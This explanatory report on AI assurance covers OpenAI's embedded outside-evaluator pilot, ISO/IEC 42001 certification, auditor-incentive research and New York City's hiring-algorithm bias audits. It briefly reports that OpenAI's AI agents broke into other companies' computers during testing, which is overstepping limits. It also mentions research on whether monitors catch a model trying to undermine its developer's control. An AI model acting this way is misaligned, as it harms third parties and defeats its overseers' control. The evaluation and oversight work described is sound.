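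Their letter went to OpenAI's oversight groups, including its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board. A month earlier, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had to ask the company when that committee learned of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and what role the committee had in the work with independent auditors.

### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it didn't. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its safety work from inside the company.

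Anthropic publicly pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and its rival OpenAI publicly took up the idea on September 12, when Altman made a similar promise. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI did not mention that promise and instead presented the program as a way of fulfilling the White House Accord, which he thinks it plausibly does.

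Evaluators who work with several developers can spread good practice as well as check for it, because what they learn about testing at one developer can improve their work at the next. They can also become too close to their clients. Apollo had done joint research with OpenAI before the pilot, and Balesni had moved from one to the other. OpenAI's rules for the program cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, conversations with employees and publication, so the company has formalized some of the contacts that its researchers had managed themselves.

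The access is temporary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review the company's internal tests for problems such as deception. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of their tasks is to find out whether a monitor could detect the relevant reasoning if a model tried to undermine its developer's control, which is close to what the July 2025 paper recommended that companies measure. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what Apollo was not allowed to examine.

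## Certification to the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants outside approval of its AI governance is more likely to buy a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 than to host outside evaluators in its offices for months, as OpenAI now does. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published this international standard for managing AI in December 2023. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM have certificates, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

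ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it prescribes how a company organizes, documents and reviews its work, not how safe its product must be. Private certifiers, not ISO, audit companies and issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies approve the certifiers.

### What the standard requires

The standard is meant for any organization that makes, sells or uses AI, from a dental practice with a transcription tool to a developer such as OpenAI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces its full text, which requires top managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organization must assess the risks of its AI systems, choose measures to control them and check that the measures work. It must also assess how each system could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. It must repeat these assessments at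 planned intervals or when it plans a significant change.

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, including a plan for telling users about incidents and a process for reporting concerns about the company's AI. A company doesn't have to use all 38. It writes a "statement of applicability," which lists the controls it needs and gives its reasons for leaving out the rest.

Most of the important choices belong to the company:

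| Requirement | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which activities the management system covers |
| Risk assessment | Which risks are acceptable |
| Impact assessment | Who, if anyone, outside the company sees the results |
| Controls | Which of the 38 to use, and what to add |
| Testing | How to test a system and what results are good enough |
| Internal audit and management review | How often to hold them |

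Suppose two banks use AI to decide on loans. One won't use a model that refuses more than 1 in 100 creditworthy applicants, while the other allows up to 1 in 10. Both can earn the certificate if each writes down its limit, tests its model against that limit, gets the right manager to approve the remaining risk and meets the standard's other requirements.

For a company that builds powerful models, the standard sets no limit on how much a model may help someone make a weapon, and it doesn't require the capability thresholds found in most frontier safety frameworks. It defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organization carries out its plans and gets the results it planned. A company with modest plans can therefore be fully effective by this definition, which leaves plenty of room for means-ends decoupling.

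This approach can reasonably be defended. No single threshold could suit both a dentist and OpenAI, and many companies that use AI have never listed their systems or decided who is responsible for them. The standard requires them to do both, and to consider harm to other people as well as to themselves. It also comes with detailed guidance, which recommends, for example, anonymity and protection from reprisals for people who report concerns. But a company that ignores the guidance doesn't have to explain why.

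### How a company gets certified

Certifiers follow two sets of rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses a checklist that goes through both sets clause by clause, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

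A company first proposes a scope, meaning the activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all the significant processes and risks of any AI system it covers. For example, a bank that certifies its loan model shouldn't be able to leave out the data used to train it, but it can leave out its fraud detector.

The company must also disclose whether a consultancy helped it prepare. If it wants to withhold confidential material, such as source code, the certifier must decide whether a proper audit is possible without it.

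The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the company's documents to learn how its management system is supposed to work and whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch people work and read records to check whether the company follows its own policies.

Auditors work from samples. If a company has 40 AI systems and never assessed the risks of two of them, auditors who pick eight at random have about a 64 percent chance of missing both (32/40 × 31/39). At the closing meeting, the auditors must warn the company that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain.

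A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. It is major if, roughly, it casts doubt on the whole system. The certifier must verify that the company has fixed any major nonconformity before granting a certificate. If the certifier can't verify this within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to fix it is enough. The auditors must not suggest solutions, because that would be consulting. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

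A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a fuller audit before the certificate expires. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the follow-up audits. Anyone can ask a certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. The audit report stays confidential unless the company releases it, as Microsoft does for Microsoft 365 through an online portal.

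### Rules for the certifiers

Several rules are meant to keep certifiers independent. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or perform their internal audits under another name. An auditor who has worked as a consultant for a company normally has to wait two years before auditing it. A certifier may not suggest that certification will be easier for companies that hire a particular consultancy.

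Each auditor needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. The team leader should also have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so when the rules came out, so three audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can count instead during a transition period of up to two years after 2025. During that period, a team leader may have much more experience with information security than with AI.

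Under these rules, the company still chooses its certifier, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. The certifier must examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its judgment, but it loses business if a dissatisfied client leaves.

### What two certificates cover

The Danish company Auditdata got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in April 2026. The certificate covers the company's use of AI to support software development and operation, provide consulting services and run its internal processes (Auditdata, 2026). It doesn't mention AI features in the products Auditdata sells. This scope is legitimate, since a programmer's AI assistant can introduce a security flaw or leak confidential code. But a customer who saw only the words "ISO 42001 certified" might assume that an auditor had examined how the company manages AI in its products.

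A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the American software company Automation Anywhere has a much broader scope. It covers all the AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers, including AI agents and features that use other companies' language models. It shows customers that an auditor examined how Automation Anywhere manages those models, but the auditor did not certify the models themselves. The certificate states that it "shall in no way imply" that the company's products or services are certified. Auditdata's certificate has a similar warning about labeling products.

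Marketing can obscure these warnings. Anaplan, another certified software company, contrasts vendors' promises with "an independently audited system that actually proves those commitments." An audit can give evidence that a company has a working process for keeping its commitments, but it can't prove that the company's AI is fair or safe. A customer has to read the certification's scope to learn which AI the process covers.

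### Who has a certificate

Nobody publishes an official total. NovelVista, a company that sells training courses, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organizations by mid-2026. That is weak evidence, but ISO's own count doesn't offer a better figure. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) summarizes that count without listing ISO/IEC 42001 at all:

| Standard | Subject | Certificates in the 2024 survey |
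|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,474,118 |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 676,232 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 96,709 |

If the estimate of 350 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is roughly right, ISO 9001 has about 4,000 times as many. But the AI standard is much newer, and some of its early adopters supply AI to a large part of the economy.

In November 2024, AWS announced a certificate for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers. Anthropic (2025) announced its own in January 2025. Schellman certified both companies before ISO published its special rules for certifiers of AI management systems. Microsoft has one certificate for its Copilot assistants in Microsoft 365 and, according to its Microsoft Azure announcement, another for Security Copilot and the AI models it offers through its cloud.

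OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a broader scope, with an AI management system that covers its consumer and business products and models. Its information security certificate covers only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The description leaves unclear whether the AI certificate covers unreleased models during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers during such testing in 2026.

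AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. That could mean that AWS manages those four services very well, that the sample missed a problem, or that the auditors were lenient, and the announcement alone doesn't show which. Neither AWS's announcement nor Anthropic's gives an example of a product that the company changed or delayed because of the standard.

### Why companies want one

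Much of the demand for certification comes from customers. Before a bank buys software that uses AI, its purchasing department may send the supplier a long questionnaire about risk assessments, training data and incidents. A certificate lets the supplier answer many of those questions at once.

Suppose a supplier has 200 such customers, and each questionnaire takes two days of staff time. If the certificate cuts that to half a day, the supplier saves 300 days of work, whether or not its AI has become safer. Its customers also save time, and a customer's employee who chose a certified supplier can point to the certificate if something goes wrong, much as the managers Meyer and Rowan describe could point to a forecast nobody had read.

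Consultancies have a further reason to get certified, because they can use the experience to advise clients. When KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own certificate, it said boards and regulators were asking companies to show they had appropriate controls, and that it could now share its experience with clients facing the same questions. Advisers who have adopted a practice themselves can help it spread quickly when they recommend it.

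Suppliers also spread the standard to their customers. AWS tells customers that its certificate doesn't certify them but may make it easier to get their own. ISO's management standards share clause numbers and much of their wording, and certifiers may combine audits. A company already certified for information security can therefore add AI to a system it knows, and perhaps to an audit it had already planned. This saves money but also encourages companies to treat AI as one more set of documents in a familiar format.

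Law has had less influence so far. CEPA notes that the EU has postponed some of its most demanding rules on high-risk AI until 2027 and 2028. DQS, a certifier that would gain if certification were enough to comply with the EU's AI Act, acknowledges in *ISO 42001 explained* that it isn't. According to iTeh's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, but that status alone doesn't give it legal force.

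A separate European standard for providers of high-risk AI was published in July 2026. Once the European Commission formally recognizes it, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards and warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost.

The supply of certifiers is growing unevenly. BSI, the British standards company, describes the market for AI certification as "becoming crowded" and reports that it now has accreditation from British, Dutch and American bodies (BSI, 2026). But *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four certifiers as of September. The market may include many certifiers that no accreditation body has checked for this standard.

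### How ISO 9000 spread around the world

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on accidents or other harm. Researchers have spent decades studying older management standards that share its basic design.

Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson studied the spread of the ISO 9000 family of quality management standards, which includes ISO 9001, in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002). They used data on certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998 and looked at trade between countries, the size of the state's role in each economy and the amount foreign multinationals had invested in each country.

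They concluded that governments and multinationals were the main sources of coercive pressure to get certified. Certificates also spread between countries that traded heavily with each other and between countries that competed for the same export markets. If Thai manufacturers got certificates, for example, Malaysian manufacturers selling similar goods to the same buyers had reason to get them too, even if the two countries traded little with each other.

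The study used national totals, so it couldn't trace how certification spread from one firm to the next or show whether quality improved. It does suggest how the AI standard could spread. Large buyers such as banks and governments could make a certificate a condition of sale, and suppliers would then need one to keep up with their competitors. A company under this pressure has a much stronger reason to get the certificate than to improve anything the buyer doesn't check.

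### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001, the environmental standard, also lets companies set their own goals. It requires outside audits but doesn't make companies publish the results. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), whose title refers to this limited enforcement, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others. The difference remained after they accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and legal violations, and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek certification.

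This is the best evidence here for certification. It conflicts with the finding that compulsory certification in Responsible Care had no discernible effect on emissions. One possible reason is that companies that choose certification want help with a problem they already plan to fix, while companies forced into it want to pass the audit. If so, certification would become less useful as more buyers demanded it. Another possible reason is that Potoski and Prakash did not fully correct for selection.

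*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001: A Rational Myth?* (2007), by Olivier Boiral, draws on interviews at Canadian organizations certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Boiral found that external pressure and a desire for legitimacy had motivated much of the adoption, and that the resulting system was often ceremonial. People kept up the documents and procedures for the auditors, but the standard was only loosely connected to their daily work.

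In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann surveyed certified American facilities about how thoroughly they used the standard in practice. Some followed it daily and others did not. The facilities that followed it closely had better environmental performance than those that didn't.

Managers may exaggerate when they describe their own diligence, and a well-run plant may be good at both following procedures and cutting pollution. Even so, the study helps reconcile Boiral's findings with Potoski and Prakash's, because certified plants can improve on average even if many of them change little. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which plants improved, and the auditor, who could tell, works for the plant.

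### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor. The state requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors, as companies do for ISO certification.

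Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the board, they randomly divided 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. One group continued to hire its own auditors. For the other, they made several changes:

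- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could no longer choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so their pay didn't depend on pleasing the factory.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories soon after the auditor's visit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

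Random assignment removes the selection effect that complicates research on Responsible Care and ISO 14001. Chance determined which factories got the new system, so careful factories were about equally likely to end up in either group.

An invented example shows why the changes should work together. Suppose an auditor finds pollution above the legal limit. If she reports it, there is a 40 percent chance that the factory will replace her, costing her $30,000 in future fees, so her expected loss is $12,000. If she lies, there is a 2 percent chance that somebody will find out and she will lose $100,000, so her expected loss is $2,000, which is $10,000 less than if she is honest.

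If the factory can't replace the auditor, she loses nothing by being honest. If technicians also recheck one audit in five and always catch a lie when they do, the expected cost of lying rises to $20,000, so even an auditor who doesn't value honesty for its own sake would report what she found.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine dust, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would pass without looking implausibly good.

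Under the new system, auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully about factories in the new system than about those that hired them directly. This is strong evidence that incentives caused the false reports, since these auditors had the same training and equipment in both groups.

The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. This modest reduction would move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile if emissions followed a bell curve. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

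The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Random assignment without rechecks might have achieved much less. A related experiment the same researchers published in 2018 suggests that extra inspections alone aren't enough. When the board inspected some factories about twice as often, average emissions barely changed.

### Could AI certifiers work this way?

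An AI certifier faces a similar conflict of interest. Its client chooses it, pays it and may hire someone else for the next three-year cycle. This conflict doesn't prove that AI certifiers give false reports. Accreditation bodies supervise them, and a large certifier has a reputation with thousands of other clients to protect. But Gujarat's auditors were dishonest even though they also needed government approval.

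The payment reform would be fairly easy to copy. Companies could pay their fees into a fund run by an accreditation body, which would assign each company a qualified certifier at random. This would require enough certifiers who understand the technology, and a country with only four would have few to draw from. Companies would also have to trust their trade secrets to a certifier they hadn't chosen, though Gujarat's factories had to let assigned auditors in too.

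An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is harder to recheck than a measurement of pollution. A technician can measure the dust from a chimney again and compare both readings with the legal limit. The auditor, by contrast, judges whether a company's process for assessing risk is adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree. If a second auditor finds the process inadequate, the first may have been lenient or had a different opinion.

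Some parts of an AI audit are easier to recheck. A second team could check whether a risk assessment existed before a product launch, whether staff ran the tests listed in the company's plan, and whether customers received the approved version. Accurate reports on those points would make it harder for companies to have policies they don't follow, but would not show whether the company had chosen a sensible limit. In Gujarat the government set the pollution limit, so an honest report showed whether a factory was exceeding it.

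Gujarat's factories also knew that the state pollution board could shut them down. A company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may lose its certificate and some customers, but it can generally keep selling its AI. Honest audits would therefore change its conduct less, unless large buyers required the certificate or a regulator acted on the findings.

An accreditation body could find out how serious the problem is without changing who pays for audits. It could send a second team to a random tenth of the companies certified each year, without telling the first team which ones, and publish how often the second team found a major nonconformity that the first had missed. If the first team was more lenient in most cases where the two differed, ordinary disagreement between auditors would be an unlikely explanation.

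## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and the firms that sell audits and advice

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but since July 5, 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain kinds of software to screen applicants to get an outside bias audit and publish the results. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial hiring software. The auditors, lawyers and consultants whom employers hired to help them comply answered many of the questions the law left open.

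### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion, but only if the software replaces or "substantially" assists human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

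An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer generally doesn't have to provide one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation.

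The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. These figures come from an example in the city's rules:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
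| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

White men have the highest rate of any group in the full example, so the ratio for Black men is 42.0 divided by 52.2, or 0.81. Under the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and warrants investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

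In the city's full example, only one of the 14 groups, the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, has a ratio below 0.8 and so fails the four-fifths rule. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because such small numbers are unreliable, the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. These women make up 0.7 percent, so an auditor could omit their result.

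If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, for a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at one-third the rate of men, a ratio of 0.33.

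### Why few employers published an audit

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audit reports posted by 18 of the 391 employers and notices posted by 13 (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

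The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that theirs didn't "substantially" assist hiring decisions. Others may have sent notices by email or posted an audit where the students didn't find it. Still others may not have known about the law, or may have been looking for an auditor or keeping a completed audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," because an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption. The 18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 6 percent if 300 did.

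The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Two employers can use the same software, but only one may need an audit, because it gives the software's score more weight than any other factor. The regulator can't easily check this because it depends on how each employer makes decisions internally.

Some employers probably hid bad results. Nearly all the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, yet auditors told another research team that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

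An employer may save money by hiding a bad audit. Using one tool illegally every day for a year could lead to roughly $550,000 in fines, but only if the city acts, while publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 gives any rejected applicant's lawyer evidence to use. Federal agencies have been less of a threat since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

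### What the published audits leave out

The tools did worse in a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered for *Auditing the Audits*. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. In 83 percent, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 percent of men, a ratio of 0.90. If another 20 applicants didn't give their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women is 45 out of 120, and the ratio falls to 0.75. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70 percent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

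Auditors may use invented test data if an employer doesn't have enough real data. One audit used random numbers as applicants' scores, so it couldn't measure how the tool treats real people.

The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide discrimination. In this invented example, a tool favors white applicants for one job and Black applicants for another:

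| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.60 |
| Office clerk | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 160 of 400 | 160 of 400 | 1.00 |

A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). A company that hires only warehouse workers could contribute its data to the audit pool and post the pool's perfect score.

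### How auditors decided what an audit was

The city's rules specify the arithmetic in detail but leave much of the audit to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors must decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people working under the law in its first six months to learn how auditors made these decisions.

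The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, some prepared clients for another firm's audit, some advised clients on reducing bias, and some certified that an audit had been done properly. Several did more than one of these jobs. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent, although the rules bar employees of the company using the tool from serving as its independent auditor.

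Getting data was often the hardest part of an audit. Employers usually rent hiring software from a vendor, which holds much of the data but isn't required by the law to share it. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed this meant their tools couldn't be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Auditors sometimes guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit.

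Auditors could also cheat by choosing favorable data. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The interviews show that an honest audit depended heavily on the auditor's own standards, since nobody licensed auditors or rechecked their work. How often auditors cheated is unclear from the interviews, and they are unlikely to admit it.

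Clients often asked first whether an audit was worth the money. One auditor said that clients who got bad results went through something like the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Some then went further than the law required. One auditor said the work got clients thinking about responsible AI, and another said it gave ordinary staff a reason to speak up about how their company used AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring algorithms for jobs in New York, though nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software were fairer.

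### How advisers turn a vague law into a routine

Lauren Edelman developed the idea of legal endogeneity by studying what happened after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The process begins with a vague rule. The Act banned employment discrimination but didn't specify how employers had to prevent it. Lawyers and personnel managers then recommended written policies and internal complaint procedures, often exaggerating the legal risk of going without them. As more employers adopted these measures, they became the normal way to comply. Courts eventually began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they worked.

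In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues tested the last step using 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' policies and procedures. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. A practice that employers' advisers had promoted thus became part of the law.

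The first three steps happened in New York. The vague rule is that the law covers only tools that "substantially" assist a decision. Law firms soon told clients whether their tools were covered, and the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, offered guidance in *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out detailed criteria that practicing auditors derived from the law and their own experience. The audit firm Eticas built software to automate the required tests, and its founder and its lead data scientist described the problems they encountered to help other cities draft similar laws (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

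A short report with tables of impact ratios and little explanation became a common form of compliance. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, wrote more than half of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Some employers reported identical results, probably because they shared pooled data. Although the reports looked similar, auditors had chosen different groups for comparison. As a result, more than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition.

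The city nearly completed the fourth step. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), a summary from a firm that sells bias audits. If a regulator finds almost nothing wrong with what companies post, the companies learn that those documents are good enough. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who oversees public agencies' performance, called the city's enforcement "ineffective," according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The process would be complete if judges began to treat a published audit as evidence that an employer doesn't discriminate.

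Companies also influenced the law more directly, through lobbying. Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules and found that software vendors pushed for a narrower definition of the tools covered. Civil society groups wanted to remove the word "substantially," but it stayed. Such lobbying happens in the open before a rule takes effect, while legal endogeneity works afterward, through thousands of private decisions about what compliance means, so it is harder for the public to notice or oppose.

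### Enforcement since the comptroller's audit

The law remains in force. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the city agency promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, and they tell employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Their prediction is reasonable, but they write for DCI, one of the three leading audit firms, which would profit if employers believed it.

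In mid-2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. The agency has since gained a more aggressive leader, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

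Better enforcement of Local Law 144 could reveal which employers use covered tools and withhold their audits, but it can't make anyone fix a biased tool, because the law requires only disclosure. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people about AI used in employment decisions and has also banned discriminatory uses of it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers at Nelson Mullins. An Illinois employer therefore can't comply just by disclosing that its tool is biased.

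### Consultants and management fashion

Consultants also spread practices that no law requires. In *Management Fashion* (1996), Eric Abrahamson of Columbia Business School described how consultancies, business schools, management gurus and the business press compete to set trends. They have to persuade managers that a technique is rational (an efficient way to reach an important goal) and progressive (better than what came before). Managers who adopt the technique look competent, at least until a newer one replaces it.

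Abrahamson thought fashionable techniques could be useful, since demand for them can come from real economic and technical problems. AI governance clearly addresses some of these problems. But a consultant earns money when a client adopts a practice, whether or not it works, and may gain more from selling the next practice than from measuring the results of the last.

Research on AI auditors outside New York suggests that few measure those results. Daniel Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 people who worked in or around AI ethics auditing for *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Auditing* (2024). The audits tended to follow the stages of a financial audit, but usually lacked a good measure of success, a public report, or much involvement from the people the AI affected. Auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and whether a system's decisions could be explained. They also interpreted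 unclear regulations for clients and shared what they learned with regulators, so they helped define practices as well as spread them.

In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that three of the largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY and PwC, were preparing to sell AI assurance, a formal outside opinion on whether a system or a company's claims about it meet stated criteria. These firms could make AI audits more uniform because they have thousands of clients and train their staff in the same methods. They have long experience with evidence, documentation and rules on independence, though not necessarily with testing AI.

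One of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed already followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. The standard allows two levels. For "reasonable" assurance, the firm collects enough evidence to state that a claim is correct in all important respects. For "limited" assurance, it does less work and reports only whether it noticed anything that suggests the claim is wrong. A client could advertise either as independent assurance, so a buyer has to read the opinion to know how much work the firm did.

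### When the same firm advises and audits

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million from consulting and other services. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors of public companies from selling those clients many other services. An auditor who also sells a client other services risks losing that business by reporting a serious problem, and may have to criticize a system that colleagues helped design.

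Studies of financial auditing disagree about how much harm results when auditors also sell advice to the companies they audit. In 2002, Richard Frankel and colleagues found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. The same year, Mark DeFond and colleagues found that auditors who earned more from these services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Neither study settles the question, because companies that buy a lot of advice also differ in other ways from those that don't.

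Local Law 144 protects auditors' independence less than the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers do. An auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the city's rules don't expressly ban auditors from selling other advice to the same client, as the certifiers' rules do. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed had audited companies they already worked with, and two said that advisory work paid better than helping clients complete an audit. The employer also chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that led to false reports in the Gujarat experiment.

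Some auditors defended working closely with clients. One said her clients' records were so poor that she had to help improve them before she could do a decent audit. An employer could solve this problem by hiring one firm to prepare its data and another to audit the tool. That would cost more and might be hard for a small company, but the second firm would have no stake in the first firm's work.

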